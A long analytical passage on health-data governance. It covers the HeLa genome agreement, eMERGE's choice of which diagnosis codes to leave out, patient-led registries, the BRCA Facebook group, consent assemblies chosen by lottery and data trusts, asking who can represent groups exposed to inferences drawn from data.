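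In March 2013 a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory published the genome of HeLa cells. This was legal, but the team had not asked the family of Henrietta Lacks, whose tumor the cells came from. Although the cells have changed a lot as a cancer and over decades of growth, much of the sequence is still hers, and a grandchild shares about a quarter of her DNA. After relatives objected, the team took the data down, and the leaders of the National Institutes of Health met the family several times. In August they announced an agreement. Researchers now have to apply to see the full HeLa genome, say what they want it for and acknowledge the family's contribution. A working group of six, including two members of the Lacks family, reviews the applications.

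By the standards above, the two relatives have a well-defined remit and strongly resemble the people they represent. Their authorisation is weaker, since Lacks's descendants did not elect them, and in 2017 relatives quarrelled publicly over who spoke for the family. They also have no veto, because they hold two of the six seats on a group that advises the director of the National Institutes of Health, who makes the final decision. The arrangement is closer to well-organised consultation than to consent, which seems right for a group with no formal way of choosing its representatives.

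The agreement also cannot stop people from reading the genome. Laboratories everywhere have HeLa cells, anyone with a sequencing machine can read their DNA, and the policy applies only to researchers whom the National Institutes of Health funds or who want its copy of the data. Outsiders had downloaded the European data before the team removed them. The agreement mainly gave the family a say over the official copy, and some recognition, 62 years after doctors took the cells.

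### Who chose the codes in eMERGE

In the eMERGE network, which links genetic data to medical records, researchers decided on patients' behalf how to protect them. After the Supreme Court's abortion ruling and new state bans on gender-affirming care, the network's ten sites reconsidered which diagnosis and procedure codes to collect. Lewis and colleagues, who belong to the network, report that each site proposed codes to leave out, a survey measured agreement among the sites, and a joint discussion settled the list. The sites dropped codes for elective abortion, gender transition and suspected child abuse. They considered dropping codes for mental health, substance use and medical errors, but kept them.

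Patients did not take part in these choices. Before the study began, the network asked them for feedback, mainly on making its materials understandable. The researchers' scientific goals largely decided what stayed. Codes related to hormones, for example, overlap with breast and prostate cancer, which the network studies. Otherwise, the test was roughly whether a code could lead directly to legal action against a participant. That is a sensible way to judge the risk of prosecution, but it works poorly for stigma, and patients with addictions or mental illnesses might have chosen differently.

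On Salkin's account, the researchers were informal representatives whom nobody had authorised. There is still a good case for what they did. They withheld data instead of giving them away, so they made no concession on the patients' behalf. Asking for a transgender patient to join the discussion would have required someone to come forward when doing so was risky. The transgender and gender-diverse participants the network did interview said they worried about the safety of sharing data on gender identity, so they may well have approved of withholding them. But they should have had a say in whether the protection was worth the lost research.

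The rules show how hard it is to hide a group. A record of a hysterectomy could reveal that someone is a transgender man, but most people who have the operation are women with unrelated conditions. The network therefore had to work out which patients might be transgender in order to protect them. It removed the procedure only if other codes pointed to gender transition or if any field for sex or gender contained a value other than female.

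Inside the network, a researcher who wants to use the data must submit a short proposal and tick a box if the work could be sensitive or stigmatising. A steering committee reviews the proposal and may consult outside experts, including community members. Any site can withhold its own patients' data from a particular paper. When a group has fewer than ten people, the network merges racial and ethnic categories, which makes individuals harder to identify but can make small groups invisible in the results.

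These protections do not apply in the federal repository where the network had to deposit the data. There, a committee at the National Human Genome Research Institute decides who gets access, mainly by checking each request against the limits set by the depositing institution. Only federal employees may sit on the committee, so the patients whose records are at stake cannot. Lewis and colleagues can send it recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them. They want future studies to write data-sharing plans together with community members, and depositing institutions to list the kinds of research they do not authorise. Such a list would outlast the project's funding, though federal officials would still decide what it covers.

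## Can patient-led registries represent the people they cover?

In the eMERGE network, researchers decided which parts of patients' records were too dangerous to share. In a patient-led registry, an organisation of people with the condition, or of their parents, makes that kind of decision. Whether it can also claim to decide for everyone with the condition depends on things such as who signs up, who picks the board and who pays for the servers.

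### From joining to release

Pseudoxanthoma elasticum (PXE) is an inherited disease in which calcium builds up in the skin, eyes and blood vessels. Patrick and Sharon Terry learned in 1994 that their two children had it. Within a year Patrick, who designed fire sprinklers, and Sharon, a former college chaplain, had founded PXE International, whose blood and tissue bank later helped researchers find the gene responsible. In its own history, the organisation says it planned to act as a "firewall between patients and researchers".

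Participants in the patient organisation's registry sign a consent form on a website, then answer surveys and upload files. An Irish company, Ethlen Solutions, runs the website, and its *Terms of Service* (2024) call each participant a "Data Owner". The same clause invokes the GDPR, which has no such category and instead distinguishes data subjects, whom the data concern, from controllers, who decide how to use the data. Here the controller is the patient organisation. A participant can download, correct or withdraw her records and refuse purposes she did not consent to, but she doesn't choose the researchers.

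The American registry for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestion, is much larger and has followed about 50,000 people since 1986. According to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Patient Registry Data Requests*, clinicians and researchers review each application with the foundation's staff, checking whether the registry holds the information the study needs and whether the design will give valid results. The document does not list patients among the reviewers, and its criteria do not include the risk that a valid result might be used against people with the disease, although the foundation can refuse anyone. It is therefore hard to call this registry patient-led, even though a patient organisation owns it. The British registry is a little more open, because the Cystic Fibrosis Trust's *UK CF Registry Data Sharing Policy* (2023) requires every applicant to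 supply a plain-English summary for the trust's website.

The *CF Foundation Patient Registry Research Data Application and Confidentiality Agreement*, by Albert Faro, the American foundation's chief medical officer, sets out the terms researchers must accept. They promise to "only use the data for the exact purpose" they requested, to keep the data inside their institution, and never to use them for marketing or sales. They must also report any count below five as "<5" in published tables. Drug companies apply through a separate process.

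| | PXE International | Cystic Fibrosis Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Consent form on a website | Consent form at an accredited clinic |
| Who decides on a study | The organisation, as controller | A committee of clinicians and researchers |
| Control over papers | A right to review them | 30 days to review each manuscript |
| When someone withdraws | The research database deletes her records | The clinic stops sending new information |
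| When a project ends | The chief executive decides how to dispose of documents | Researchers destroy their files |

An agreement like the foundation's can protect people who never joined, which individual consent cannot do. If the firm in the earlier example of 200 carriers had signed one, selling its predictions to an insurer would have been a breach of contract. That would have protected the 640 flagged carriers who never joined as much as the 160 who did. The rule about small counts doesn't protect the 640 because, like k-anonymity, it only hides individual patients.

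As with Europe's health data permits, the protection ends when the research is published. The foundation releases data only to researchers who intend to publish, and its contract binds only the institution that signed it.

Withdrawal has a similar gap. When PXE participants leave, their records are deleted from the research database, but Ethlen's terms contain nothing about copies that researchers already hold or models trained on them. The cystic fibrosis agreement requires researchers to destroy the "original and any duplicate data files", which do not include trained models.

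### The women on Facebook's list

Most people with a health condition are not in a registry, but many are in Facebook groups. One of the most ambitious attempts to give patients control of data began in such a group.

Andrea Downing carries a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In 2012, before a preventive mastectomy, she joined the BRCA Sisterhood, a "closed" Facebook support group whose posts only members could read. In 2018, after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had collected Facebook users' data without permission, she looked into what outsiders could learn about her group. According to Cancer Today, she found that she could download every member's name, together with details such as employer, hometown and email address. Only women with mutations linked to hereditary cancer could join, so the list identified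 everyone on it as a carrier. Her collaborator Fred Trotter, a health-data specialist, used a browser extension to download more than 10,000 names, according to Healthcare IT News' *Facebook charged with misleading users on health data visibility*.

Facebook soon stopped outsiders from seeing such lists. *Facebook Closes Loophole That Revealed Personal Data of People in ‘Closed’ Groups* (Shoot, 2018) attributes the change to the women's complaints. Facebook said the complaints had nothing to do with it and that there had been no privacy loophole. The second claim was technically defensible, because a help page had told users that anyone could see who belonged to a closed group. Downing and Trotter answered that most members and moderators didn't know this. CNN's *This breast cancer advocate says she discovered a Facebook flaw* reports that neither of them had evidence that anyone had stolen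 and sold the lists.

The leak also permitted inferences about people outside the group. A carrier's sister has about a 50% chance of carrying the same variant, compared with roughly 1 in 400 for the general population. If each of the 10,000 members had one sibling who had not joined, about 5,000 of those siblings would be carriers, though no one could tell from the list which ones.

Downing's *Our Cancer Support Group On Facebook Is Trapped* (2019) explained that the women stayed on Facebook because ten years of advice was there, and so were the people a newly diagnosed woman needed to find. She wanted the group to protect its shared identity and "make decisions collectively". That year she, Trotter and others founded a non-profit, the Light Collective, with the slogan "No aggregation without representation". Its main project was a civic data trust, an independent body that would negotiate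 for support groups over the data their members produced.

The Light Collective described the plan in an application to a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three to five support groups would join in the first year and ten to twenty in the next. Their leaders would settle how each community makes decisions, and lawyers would then negotiate contracts with researchers and technology companies. The trust's founders warned, "Governance is really hard." They wanted the trust to do more than refuse, and hoped that pooled data would help women whose test results show a genetic variant that nobody can yet interpret.

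The trust seems never to have reached that scale. Facebook held the data and had little reason to bargain. The Light Collective moved towards setting standards for AI instead. From December 2023 to June 2024, a group of patient-community leaders met every two weeks and wrote seven "Collective AI Rights for Patients" (Ostherr et al., 2025). Downing told Tradeoffs (2024), a health policy podcast, that her organisation had also joined a National Academy of Medicine working group with federal agencies, developers and health systems, which she called "a bit of a test" of how far patients could push for change. The Light Collective took in about $310,000 in 2024, according to Lucido Data.

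So an organisation that set out to control data for patients became one that speaks for them. Under the previous section's account of informal representatives, it can legitimately do that without anyone's authorisation, as long as it doesn't make concessions on their behalf. A licence to train a model on the Sisterhood's posts would have been a concession, so it would have needed a mandate from the members.

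### Who joins and who is missing

PXE International's *April 2021 eNews* (2021) reported that only 350 people had registered, or 8% of potential registrants. That implies about 4,400 potential registrants, presumably people the organisation already knew of. Estimates of how common PXE is usually range from 1 in 100,000 people to 1 in 25,000, which implies at least 80,000 cases worldwide, so the 350 were under half a percent of them. The newsletter included a concern about a "narrow sliver" of experience. Still, if the 350 patients are typical, they are enough to estimate how common a symptom is to within about five percentage points, so a registry too small to speak for a group can still support inferences about the whole group.

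People who don't know they belong to a group cannot join a registry or organisation that represents it, so even a democratic organisation cannot ask them what they think. The Light Collective cites a study of 50,726 patients of an American health system in which eight out of ten carriers of a harmful BRCA variant were unaware of it.

How a registry recruits also affects who is in it. The American cystic fibrosis registry covers people who attend an accredited clinic and agree to take part, so it misses those who get no specialist care. The British register for Poland syndrome, in which people are born with part of a chest muscle missing, recruited through TikTok and Instagram. It passed its first-year target of 100 people in just over a month, but recruiting this way very likely skewed it towards young people.

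Patients recruited online can resemble those seen in clinics. Riley Bove and colleagues compared 10,255 people with multiple sclerosis on PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients record their symptoms and treatments, with 4,039 patients at a specialist centre. The website's members were somewhat younger and more often female, but the two groups were similar in age at onset, disease duration and education.

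Similar symptoms do not imply similar opinions, though, and opinions about data sharing are where members of a registry are most likely to differ from everyone else. They are the people who agreed to share. Suppose that a share c of a group has joined a registry, and that a share s of the members vote to license its data to an AI company. If nobody knows what the others think, support in the whole group could be anything between

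$$c \times s \quad \text{and} \quad c \times s + (1 - c)$$

With 90% of members in favour, the range depends on how many people joined:

| Share of the group that joined | Lowest possible support | Highest possible support |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7% | 99% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% |
| 80% | 72% | 92% |

A registry that enrolled 80% of the group could fairly claim a majority, but at 8% its vote is almost no evidence of the group's views. Few registries of any kind enroll 80%, and a random survey of non-members would be a much cheaper way to narrow the range than recruiting them.

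### Who picks the board, and who pays

PXE International says it recruited its board, and Sharon Terry is still president and chief executive after three decades. This is understandable, since few people would do the job for so long without a child who has the disease. But neither the registry's terms nor the organisation's confidentiality rules give participants a vote, so those who dislike a decision can only withdraw. The Light Collective elected a board of seven patient leaders in 2020, but the voters were its own members, not the thousands of women in the Facebook groups whose leaders had joined.

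Researchers have studied patient organisations' industry funding more than their elections. In a 2017 paper, Matthew McCoy and colleagues examined 104 of the largest American patient organisations, those with annual revenue of at least $7.5 million. At least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on the board. A survey by Susannah Rose and colleagues, published the same year, also included small organisations. Two-thirds of the 245 that answered a question about industry funding received some, but only about 12% of those that gave a figure got more than half their income from industry. In Britain, Piotr Ozieranski and colleagues found that drug companies' annual payments to patient organisations more than doubled between 2012 and 2016, from £7.6 million to £17.3 million.

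When a US agency proposed limits on opioid prescribing in 2015, organisations funded by opioid makers were more likely to oppose them than organisations without such funding. This does not prove that the organisations changed their views to please donors, because companies may choose groups that already agree with them. People affected by a group inference may not care which explanation is right, since either way the organisation speaking for them leans towards its donors' views.

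The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation has a conflict of interest. It helped pay to develop drugs that have added years to patients' lives, and in 2014 it sold its rights to royalties on them for $3.3 billion. It also decides who may use its registry to study how well treatments work. Most patients would probably accept this arrangement gladly, but a researcher who suspected that one of those drugs was harmful would have to request the data from an organization that once had a right to royalties on it.

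Organisations without such income may instead lack the money to enforce their agreements. The charity behind the Poland syndrome register had an income of £60,614 in the year to March 2024, four trustees and 20 volunteers, according to the Charity Commission's *PIP Parents Information Portal*. In *PS Specialist Support & Stewardship*, the charity asks the public for donations to pay for expert coordination and data security for the register, which covers more than 300 families. It is hard to imagine a charity of this size suing a technology company that broke a data agreement.

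### When members disagree

People in the same group can want opposite things from research, as they do with autism. Many autistic adults see autism as a difference to accommodate, and fear that genetic studies will lead to prenatal tests and abortions. Some parents of autistic children who do not speak and need constant care want more research into causes soon.

Spectrum 10K, a British study led by Simon Baron-Cohen at the University of Cambridge, set out in August 2021 to collect DNA and health information from 10,000 autistic people. Its organisers said they were not looking for a cure and that autistic people sat on their advisory panel. Autistic campaigners still started a boycott, partly over who might later get the data, and within weeks the team paused recruitment to consult more widely. The panel had some value, but nobody outside the project had chosen its members, so their agreement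 did not bind other autistic people.

A registry run by a charity would not necessarily have done better. Autism Speaks, founded in 2005 by the grandparents of an autistic boy, became the largest American autism charity and built a database of genomes that now covers more than 10,000 people. In 2014 it announced a partnership with Google to store the data. Before the end of 2015, its board of directors had no openly autistic members, and an organisation of relatives was making the decisions about one of the largest collections of genetic data on autistic people.

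Replacing the relatives with autistic adults would not settle the matter, because adults who can serve on a board differ from the people whose parents speak for them. A majority vote would not settle it either, because one side would be bound by a decision it considers a threat to its existence or to its children's care. A registry can respect both sides' wishes about their records by letting each participant choose which studies to join, but it cannot do the same for findings. If a study of willing participants leads to a prenatal test, the test will work in anyone's pregnancy.

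In 2025 the US federal government showed how little say a registry's members may have over research on their group. In April Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, described a plan to pool data from sources such as pharmacies, insurers and smartwatches for research on the causes of autism. CBS News reported that the plan included a registry of autistic Americans. After an outcry from autistic people and many autism organisations, officials said there would be no such registry. In May the government still announced a research platform, starting with insurance claims from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes for older, disabled and poorer Americans. Autism organisations could not have withheld those records, because they did not hold them.

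### When the custodian is sold

Members also have to worry about who will hold their data in ten years. PatientsLikeMe, founded by the family of a man with a fatal nerve disease, sold a majority stake to a Chinese-backed company in 2017. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest American health insurer, bought the website in 2019 after the US government forced that investor out on security grounds. Patients had recorded their symptoms to help one another, and the website's new owner sold health insurance to them, or to people like them, though US law limits what health insurers may do with such information.

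The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron won the auction in May with a bid of $256 million, as Telehealth and Telecare Aware reported. A non-profit institute led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then outbid it with $305 million, and the sale closed in July. The institute promised to keep the existing privacy policies and to set up a privacy advisory board for consumers. Customers had no vote on any of this, but they could delete their data, and about 15% asked to. That makes almost no difference to inferences about groups, because the other 85% are more than twelve million people, far more than anyone needs to learn how a gene variant affects health.

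Companies built to give patients control have not been safer. LunaDNA let people contribute genetic data, keep ownership of it and receive a financial stake in a cryptocurrency. It closed in January 2024, according to Global Genes' *LunaDNA Shutting Down* (2024). In Endpoints News' *LunaDNA, a connector of patients and pharmaceuticals, to shutter*, its president said that revenue was growing but the company could not raise its next round of funding. PXE International's 2021 newsletter had directed new registrants to LunaDNA, and its registry now runs on Ethlen's platform. The registry survived because the patient organisation controlled it, rather than the platform, which is a real advantage of patient-led governance.

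Bastian Greshake Tzovaras, a co-founder of openSNP, decided instead to close the site, where users had published their genetic data for anyone to download since 2011. CyberInsider reported that it would close on 30 April 2025 and delete all its data. Greshake Tzovaras told 404 Media that the 23andMe bankruptcy had prompted his thinking, and that he feared what authoritarian governments might do with such data. Deletion could not remove any copies that strangers had made over the previous 14 years.

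The European Economic and Social Committee's *AI, Big Data and rare diseases* (2026), an opinion from a body that advises the EU's institutions, calls for ongoing consent in response to such risks, especially before anyone sells AI-processed health data. It names patient-led registries and data cooperatives as alternatives to corporate or state control. Ongoing consent could let members leave before a sale, but a registry close to insolvency may have nothing to sell except its data, and its creditors would object to members leaving in large numbers.

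### An AI agent for every family

Newer deals have families manage their records through a company's software. In July 2026 the Angelman Syndrome Foundation agreed to offer its families Ari, an AI agent made by the start-up Citizen Health. Angelman syndrome affects about 1 in 15,000 people, most of whom have seizures and never learn to speak. Parents often keep track of records in several hospital systems. Ari gathers these records, logs seizures that parents describe aloud and looks for clinical trials. Fierce Healthcare's *Rare disease foundation partners with Citizen Health to embed AI agent* reports that families pay nothing. The company earns its money by licensing de-identified data to drug makers.

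The foundation's chief executive, Amanda Moore, has a son with the syndrome and tested Ari herself. She used to check four hospital portals for his records. The offer is good for parents like her, and the data may help bring treatments closer. Citizen Health also offers patient groups a study of how their disease progresses, which a small charity could not afford alone. The study is built from members' medical records, so it requires no extra clinic visits.

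But a parent who wants help with seizure logs is trusting the foundation's recommendation, not weighing how the AI company licenses data. Families can decide whether to share, and the foundation decides whose software to recommend, but it is less clear whether either has a say in which drug companies buy the data or what models they train. Parents will also tell the agent more as it becomes more useful, which improves the dataset.

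The platform has about 100 advocacy groups covering 350 rare diseases, and the records of 10,000 patients, or about 29 per disease on average. For most of these diseases, the company's information about the group comes from a few dozen families who were willing and able to use an app. The company holding patients' records can also change owners, as happened with founder Farid Vij's previous health-records start-up. Invitae, a genetic testing company, bought it in 2021 and went bankrupt in 2024.

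Such arrangements can also surprise people who are not patients. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, shared anonymised conversations with a company it had set up to make customer-service software. Its users had agreed to a long set of terms, and some of its volunteers learned of the arrangement from the press in 2022. The charity stopped sharing the data within days. An organisation with excellent motives and legal consent can still do something that the people it serves would have refused.

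### What a registry cannot refuse

A registry controls its own records but not the inferences that others draw from other data. In a 2020 study, Aaron Miller and colleagues at the University of Iowa examined whether people with a single copy of a cystic fibrosis mutation, who do not have the disease, are less healthy than others. More than ten million Americans are such carriers. The researchers found 19,802 of them in commercial insurance claims, compared them with about 99,000 similar people, and reported higher risks for 57 of 59 conditions associated with cystic fibrosis. This finding is useful to a carrier's doctor and could interest a life insurer. The researchers did not need the foundation's registry, so its committee and contract had no bearing on the study.

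Data that isn't medical can also help predict a person's health conditions. Raina Merchant and colleagues asked 999 patients in Philadelphia to share their Facebook posts and medical records, and found that the language of the posts predicted all 21 kinds of condition they tested better than chance. The Light Collective's application cites this study as a reason for its data trust, because such predictions could help patients or harm them. But a trust that controlled every post in the BRCA Sisterhood would not have stopped these predictions, because the patterns came from the study's volunteers, and anyone could look for them in the posts of women who had never heard of the trust.

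A registry's power to refuse a use of its data depends on whether others can find the same information elsewhere. For a common condition such as diabetes, a registry has little of this power, because hospitals, insurers and pharmacies all hold millions of suitable records. For a very rare disease, the registry may hold most of the useful data in the world, and then researchers and companies have to accept its terms.

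PXE International used that position early on. Because it had the blood samples, it could ask for something in return, and Sharon Terry became a co-inventor on the patent for the PXE gene. The University of Hawaii gave the organisation the lead role in licensing it, according to Progress Educational Trust, and the Terrys wanted a genetic test to be cheap and widely available. This proved difficult because six mutations accounted for only 45% of patients, so a thorough test could cost up to $3,000. In a 2013 case about the BRCA genes, the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA, so a new patient group could not obtain the same kind of patent. The group could still attach conditions to its samples and records, including a ban on using any resulting model to set insurance prices or screen job applicants. Those conditions would protect people who never joined for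 as long as the data were hard to find anywhere else.

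## Could randomly chosen panels or data trusts decide instead?

Volunteers run patient registries, so their decisions may not match what others with the condition want. Choosing the decision-makers by lottery, much as courts choose juries, would avoid this. A data trust would still rely on volunteers, but its trustees would owe them a legal duty of loyalty.

### A consent assembly, step by step

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for a randomly chosen panel, called a consent assembly. The plan is a design exercise, and nobody has run such an assembly.

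A company or regulator first submits a written request that describes what it wants to do with people's data, why, and the likely effects. A data protection authority or a neutral charity then organises the assembly. It invites a random sample of people (about 10,000 to 30,000 for ordinary citizens' assemblies) and holds a lottery among those who accept. A second lottery balances the panel by age, gender, income and similar traits. Kyi and colleagues would also balance it by attitudes to privacy, because people who care little about privacy could otherwise outvote those who care a lot.

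Members spend between a day and a few months learning about the subject from the company, regulators, lawyers and campaigners, then deliberate with a neutral facilitator. Each assembly considers a purpose, such as measuring whether advertisements work, because holding one for every company would be impractical. Within that purpose, members can treat hospitals differently from shops, or browsing records differently from names. They can accept the request, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a limit on how long companies keep the data. Only recommendations with at least 75% support go forward. After a refusal, the company can revise its request and put it to another assembly. New members reconsider old decisions when the technology or the law changes.

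Anyone who dislikes an assembly's decision could opt out of it. Because the GDPR treats consent as individual, Kyi and colleagues suggest that European assemblies might begin by recommending default settings that each person can change.

Deciding by purpose works well for group inference because nobody can list in advance the groups a model will form, but a panel can decide whether insurers may estimate people's health from their shopping. The opt-out does little to protect groups because, like any individual refusal, it does not stop a model trained on other people's data.

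The 75% rule also doesn't settle what happens when neither side reaches 75%, as when 60 of 100 members favour a request. If no recommendation means no, any 26 members can block consent, while if it means the company may go ahead, any 26 can block a refusal.

### A start-up asks for photographs

Kyi and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented case. A start-up offers several online platforms money for their users' images to train an image-generating model. The platforms would share only the images of users who had agreed to "sharing data with third parties". But those users agreed before they could have foreseen such models, some have since deleted their accounts, and many photos show friends who never had an account. The platforms cannot trace all these people and already face angry users and journalists, so they request an assembly.

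The data protection authority surveys several thousand people. It invites a random selection of both those who have uploaded photos to the platforms and those who have not. It also runs a separate assembly for women and racialised people, because of how AI systems have affected them in the past. Members hear from the start-up, the platforms and independent experts, and ask what the model could produce and what would prevent misuse. The assembly refuses consent, mainly because people could not have agreed to a technology they did not know was coming. The start-up may ask again about images uploaded since then.

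Kyi and colleagues invented this ending, so it is not evidence of how a real panel would vote. Their useful idea is to give seats to people who uploaded nothing, who have no say under ordinary consent. But the story includes only one decision, and they do not say what would happen if the two assemblies disagreed. Leaving out women's accounts would not be enough to respect a refusal by women, because women appear in a large share of everyone's photos.

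### What ordinary assemblies have shown

Governments have used citizens' assemblies for advice on subjects such as climate change and abortion. Panels usually have 30 to 200 members, and the larger ones may meet for about 20 days.

Members of randomly chosen panels tend to agree. Lage, Thema and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation*, examined the recommendations of eleven European climate assemblies. Among 306 policies for reducing consumption, average approval was 93%, and three-quarters had more than 90% support. Kyi and colleagues cite these figures as typical of such panels, but the figures cover only one kind of climate policy, and Lage, Thema and colleagues counted two assemblies that worked by consensus as unanimous or nearly so. The members had also mostly developed the recommendations themselves, whereas a consent assembly would be voting on a company's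 request.

Abortion may be a better comparison, because people disagree about it more deeply. One of the eleven, the Irish assembly, also considered Ireland's abortion ban. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons, and a referendum removed the constitutional ban the following year. The assembly could not have made that recommendation under a 75% rule.

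Companies might try to sway a panel by how they present a request. Kyi and colleagues cite research in which people who discussed an issue together resisted such framing. In one of the cited studies, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found in 2003 that the effect of framing disappeared when a discussion included conflicting views, but not when everyone in it had heard the same side. A panel therefore needs members, or at least witnesses, with conflicting views.

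The lottery is also not fully random, because people choose whether to take part. Climate Assembly UK sent invitations to 30,000 households, and about 1,700 people volunteered for 110 places. The organisers could balance the panel by age or region, but they could only choose from those volunteers. Balancing by attitudes to privacy would help, but people who distrust data collection may be unwilling to answer the survey it requires.

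The biggest weakness of assemblies has been their lack of influence. In *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK* (2022), McKay, Williams and colleagues point out that such forums usually meet once and disband, so their members cannot learn from what happens next. They quote a review of citizens' juries on health policy, which found that decision-making bodies considered few of the juries' rulings. Weil (2026), in *Consensus Without Consequence*, argues that assemblies work best alongside legislatures, because going around legislators sidelines the people who would have to carry out the recommendations.

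### A panel with no carriers on it

About 1 person in 400 carries a harmful BRCA variant. The expected number of carriers on a panel of 100 people that mirrors the public is

$$100 \times \frac{1}{400} = 0.25$$

and the chance that the panel has no carrier at all is

$$\left(\frac{399}{400}\right)^{100} \approx 0.78$$

Nearly four in five panels would therefore decide about BRCA carriers with no carrier among their members. A panel would need about 1,200 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If eight in ten carriers don't know their status, as in the study the Light Collective cites, only about one panel in 20 would include someone who knew they were a carrier.

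This matters less for common conditions. If one adult in ten has diabetes, a panel of 100 will have about ten people with diabetes. But CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) reports that some scholars raise a similar objection to climate assemblies, arguing that members should also include the people most affected, such as coastal communities or oil workers. Some ordinary assemblies do the opposite and exclude anyone with a personal interest in the subject. On a panel about a gene variant, that rule would remove the few carriers the lottery happened to pick.

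Organisers could reserve seats for carriers, but by choosing how many, they would also decide whether carriers had a veto. Under the 75% rule, carriers could not stop the others from consenting if they held 20 of 100 seats, but they could if they held 26.

A separate panel of carriers only would avoid this problem, but the organisers would have to find them. A survey of 4,000 people would reach about ten carriers, only two of whom would know it. The organisers would therefore need a list from a clinic or a registry, and the panel would again be drawn from volunteers, whom the lottery was meant to replace. For genetic data, Kyi and colleagues themselves suggest that the family decide, or the community when a project concerns a particular ethnic group or region.

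### What a trustee owes

Anouk Ruhaak, writing as a Mozilla Foundation fellow, imagines patients with a particular cancer who want to share their data with researchers but worry that employers might see it. If half of them share, outsiders can easily infer things about the other half and, if the cancer is hereditary, about their relatives. She proposes that patients and their families decide together who gets access and on what conditions, with elected representatives for those who cannot take part, such as children not yet born.

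Data from far fewer than half of a group's members may be enough to make inferences about the whole group, as in the registry example, so a collective that decided to refuse would also need to stop a small minority from sharing their data elsewhere. Ruhaak notes that rules are easiest to enforce when the collective controls access to the data, but hospitals hold most patients' records.

The forms she lists include cooperatives, whose members govern the data themselves, and trusts, in which a person or organisation (the trustee) holds something for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries). In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Delacroix and Lawrence proposed that people pool their legal rights over their data in a trust, so that a trustee could demand copies of the data, move them or have them erased on behalf of thousands of people at once. A report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit,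 had said that data cannot be held in trust because they are not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trustee holds rights rather than the data themselves, and that even non-property rights can be held in trust.

The trustee's duty is much stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Trustees owe undivided loyalty, so they may receive a fee but may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. A company that earns money from the data therefore cannot be the trustee. Beneficiaries can go to court, and the trustees must then prove that they acted properly, so the beneficiaries don't have to reconstruct what happened.

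Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledged that people could not yet hand their GDPR rights to a trustee, so the law would have to change. Those rights also offer little control over inferences. People can usually move data they supplied themselves, but not a credit score that a company calculated from that data.

A trustee's loyalty to members can also harm outsiders. Suppose the 200 carriers in the registry example form a trust, and an insurer offers to pay them for their data and never raise their premiums. Every member benefits, but the 640 flagged carriers who never joined will face higher premiums. Unless the trust's terms forbid the deal, a trustee with undivided loyalty to the 200 has good reason to accept it. Tennison warns that trustees have less freedom than individuals to put other people first, so a trust has to specify who should benefit.

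If the terms named all carriers as beneficiaries, the trustee would have to refuse, and any of the 640 who found out could in principle sue. The 4,950 people flagged by mistake would still have no protection. Tennison describes another arrangement for a biobank, in which donors' representatives decide what data to collect and what to charge, while representatives of patients and the public decide who gets access and for what purposes. This gives outsiders power over the decisions that affect them most.

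### Trusts in practice

Cooperatives have a longer record than trusts. MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store their health data and choose which studies may use it. Its members vote on how it is run.

Some projects have used the word "trust" more loosely. The Open Data Institute ran three pilots from December 2018 to March 2019, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich. DataIQ's *ODI study reveals huge appetite for data trusts* describes them as tests of whether a trust could widen access to data. In 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust for data from sensors in a new district of Toronto. Sidewalk Labs wanted the data and had designed the trust itself, and residents had not asked for it. The company dropped the idea in 2019 after public opposition and abandoned the whole project in 2020.

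The closest attempt at a data trust for patients followed a mass refusal to share medical records. In May 2021 the English health service announced a new system for collecting records from family doctors and treated patients as having agreed unless they opted out. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million people opted out within a month and that officials paused the programme. Those people were only about 2% of England's population, so their refusal was a protest whose effect depended on officials choosing to respond.

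Redhead and colleagues then asked patients what would change their minds. According to PIF, a British forum for health information, focus groups generally supported a legal trust with patients among the trustees, and wanted ongoing control rather than a one-time choice. The researchers argued for making the trust a charity but did not create one. A charity must serve the public, so it could protect group members who don't contribute data better than a trust that serves only those who join.

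The project was one of three British pilots that the Cambridge-based Data Trusts Initiative supported from 2022. The others were in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon (Gardner 2022), and in a Scottish study of pregnancy and childhood. According to *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, a report from GPAI, an intergovernmental partnership on AI, most projects in a wider review performed four or five of the six core functions of a data trust. The clearest gap was in the role of the trustee, which distinguishes a trust from other ways of sharing data.

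### Who decides, and who is bound

| | Consent assembly | Data trust | Individual opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A panel chosen by lottery | Trustees, under terms that members accept | Each person |
| Who is bound | Companies using data for that purpose, if the law requires them to comply | The trustees, and anyone who signs an agreement with them | The organisation that holds the person's records |
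| Cost | £60,000 for a local assembly; millions for a national one | Not established; continuing costs for staff, lawyers and security | Little money, but time from everyone who opts out |
| Non-contributing members | May sit on the panel; gain from a refusal and are exposed by consent | Protected only if the terms cover them | No say |

Each English council in a government programme received £60,000 for an assembly, according to Involve's *Innovation in Democracy Programme Evaluation Final Report*. That is about a year's income for the charity behind the Poland syndrome register. France's climate convention of 150 people cost more than €5 million. A public authority could afford such sums for a question that affects millions of people, but a rare-disease group could not.

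Of the three, only the assembly could bind a company that already has all the data it needs. A trust can refuse to share its members' records, but it can't stop a supermarket from training a model on its own sales data. An assembly's decision could bind the supermarket, but only if a legislature gave it legal force, which none has done.

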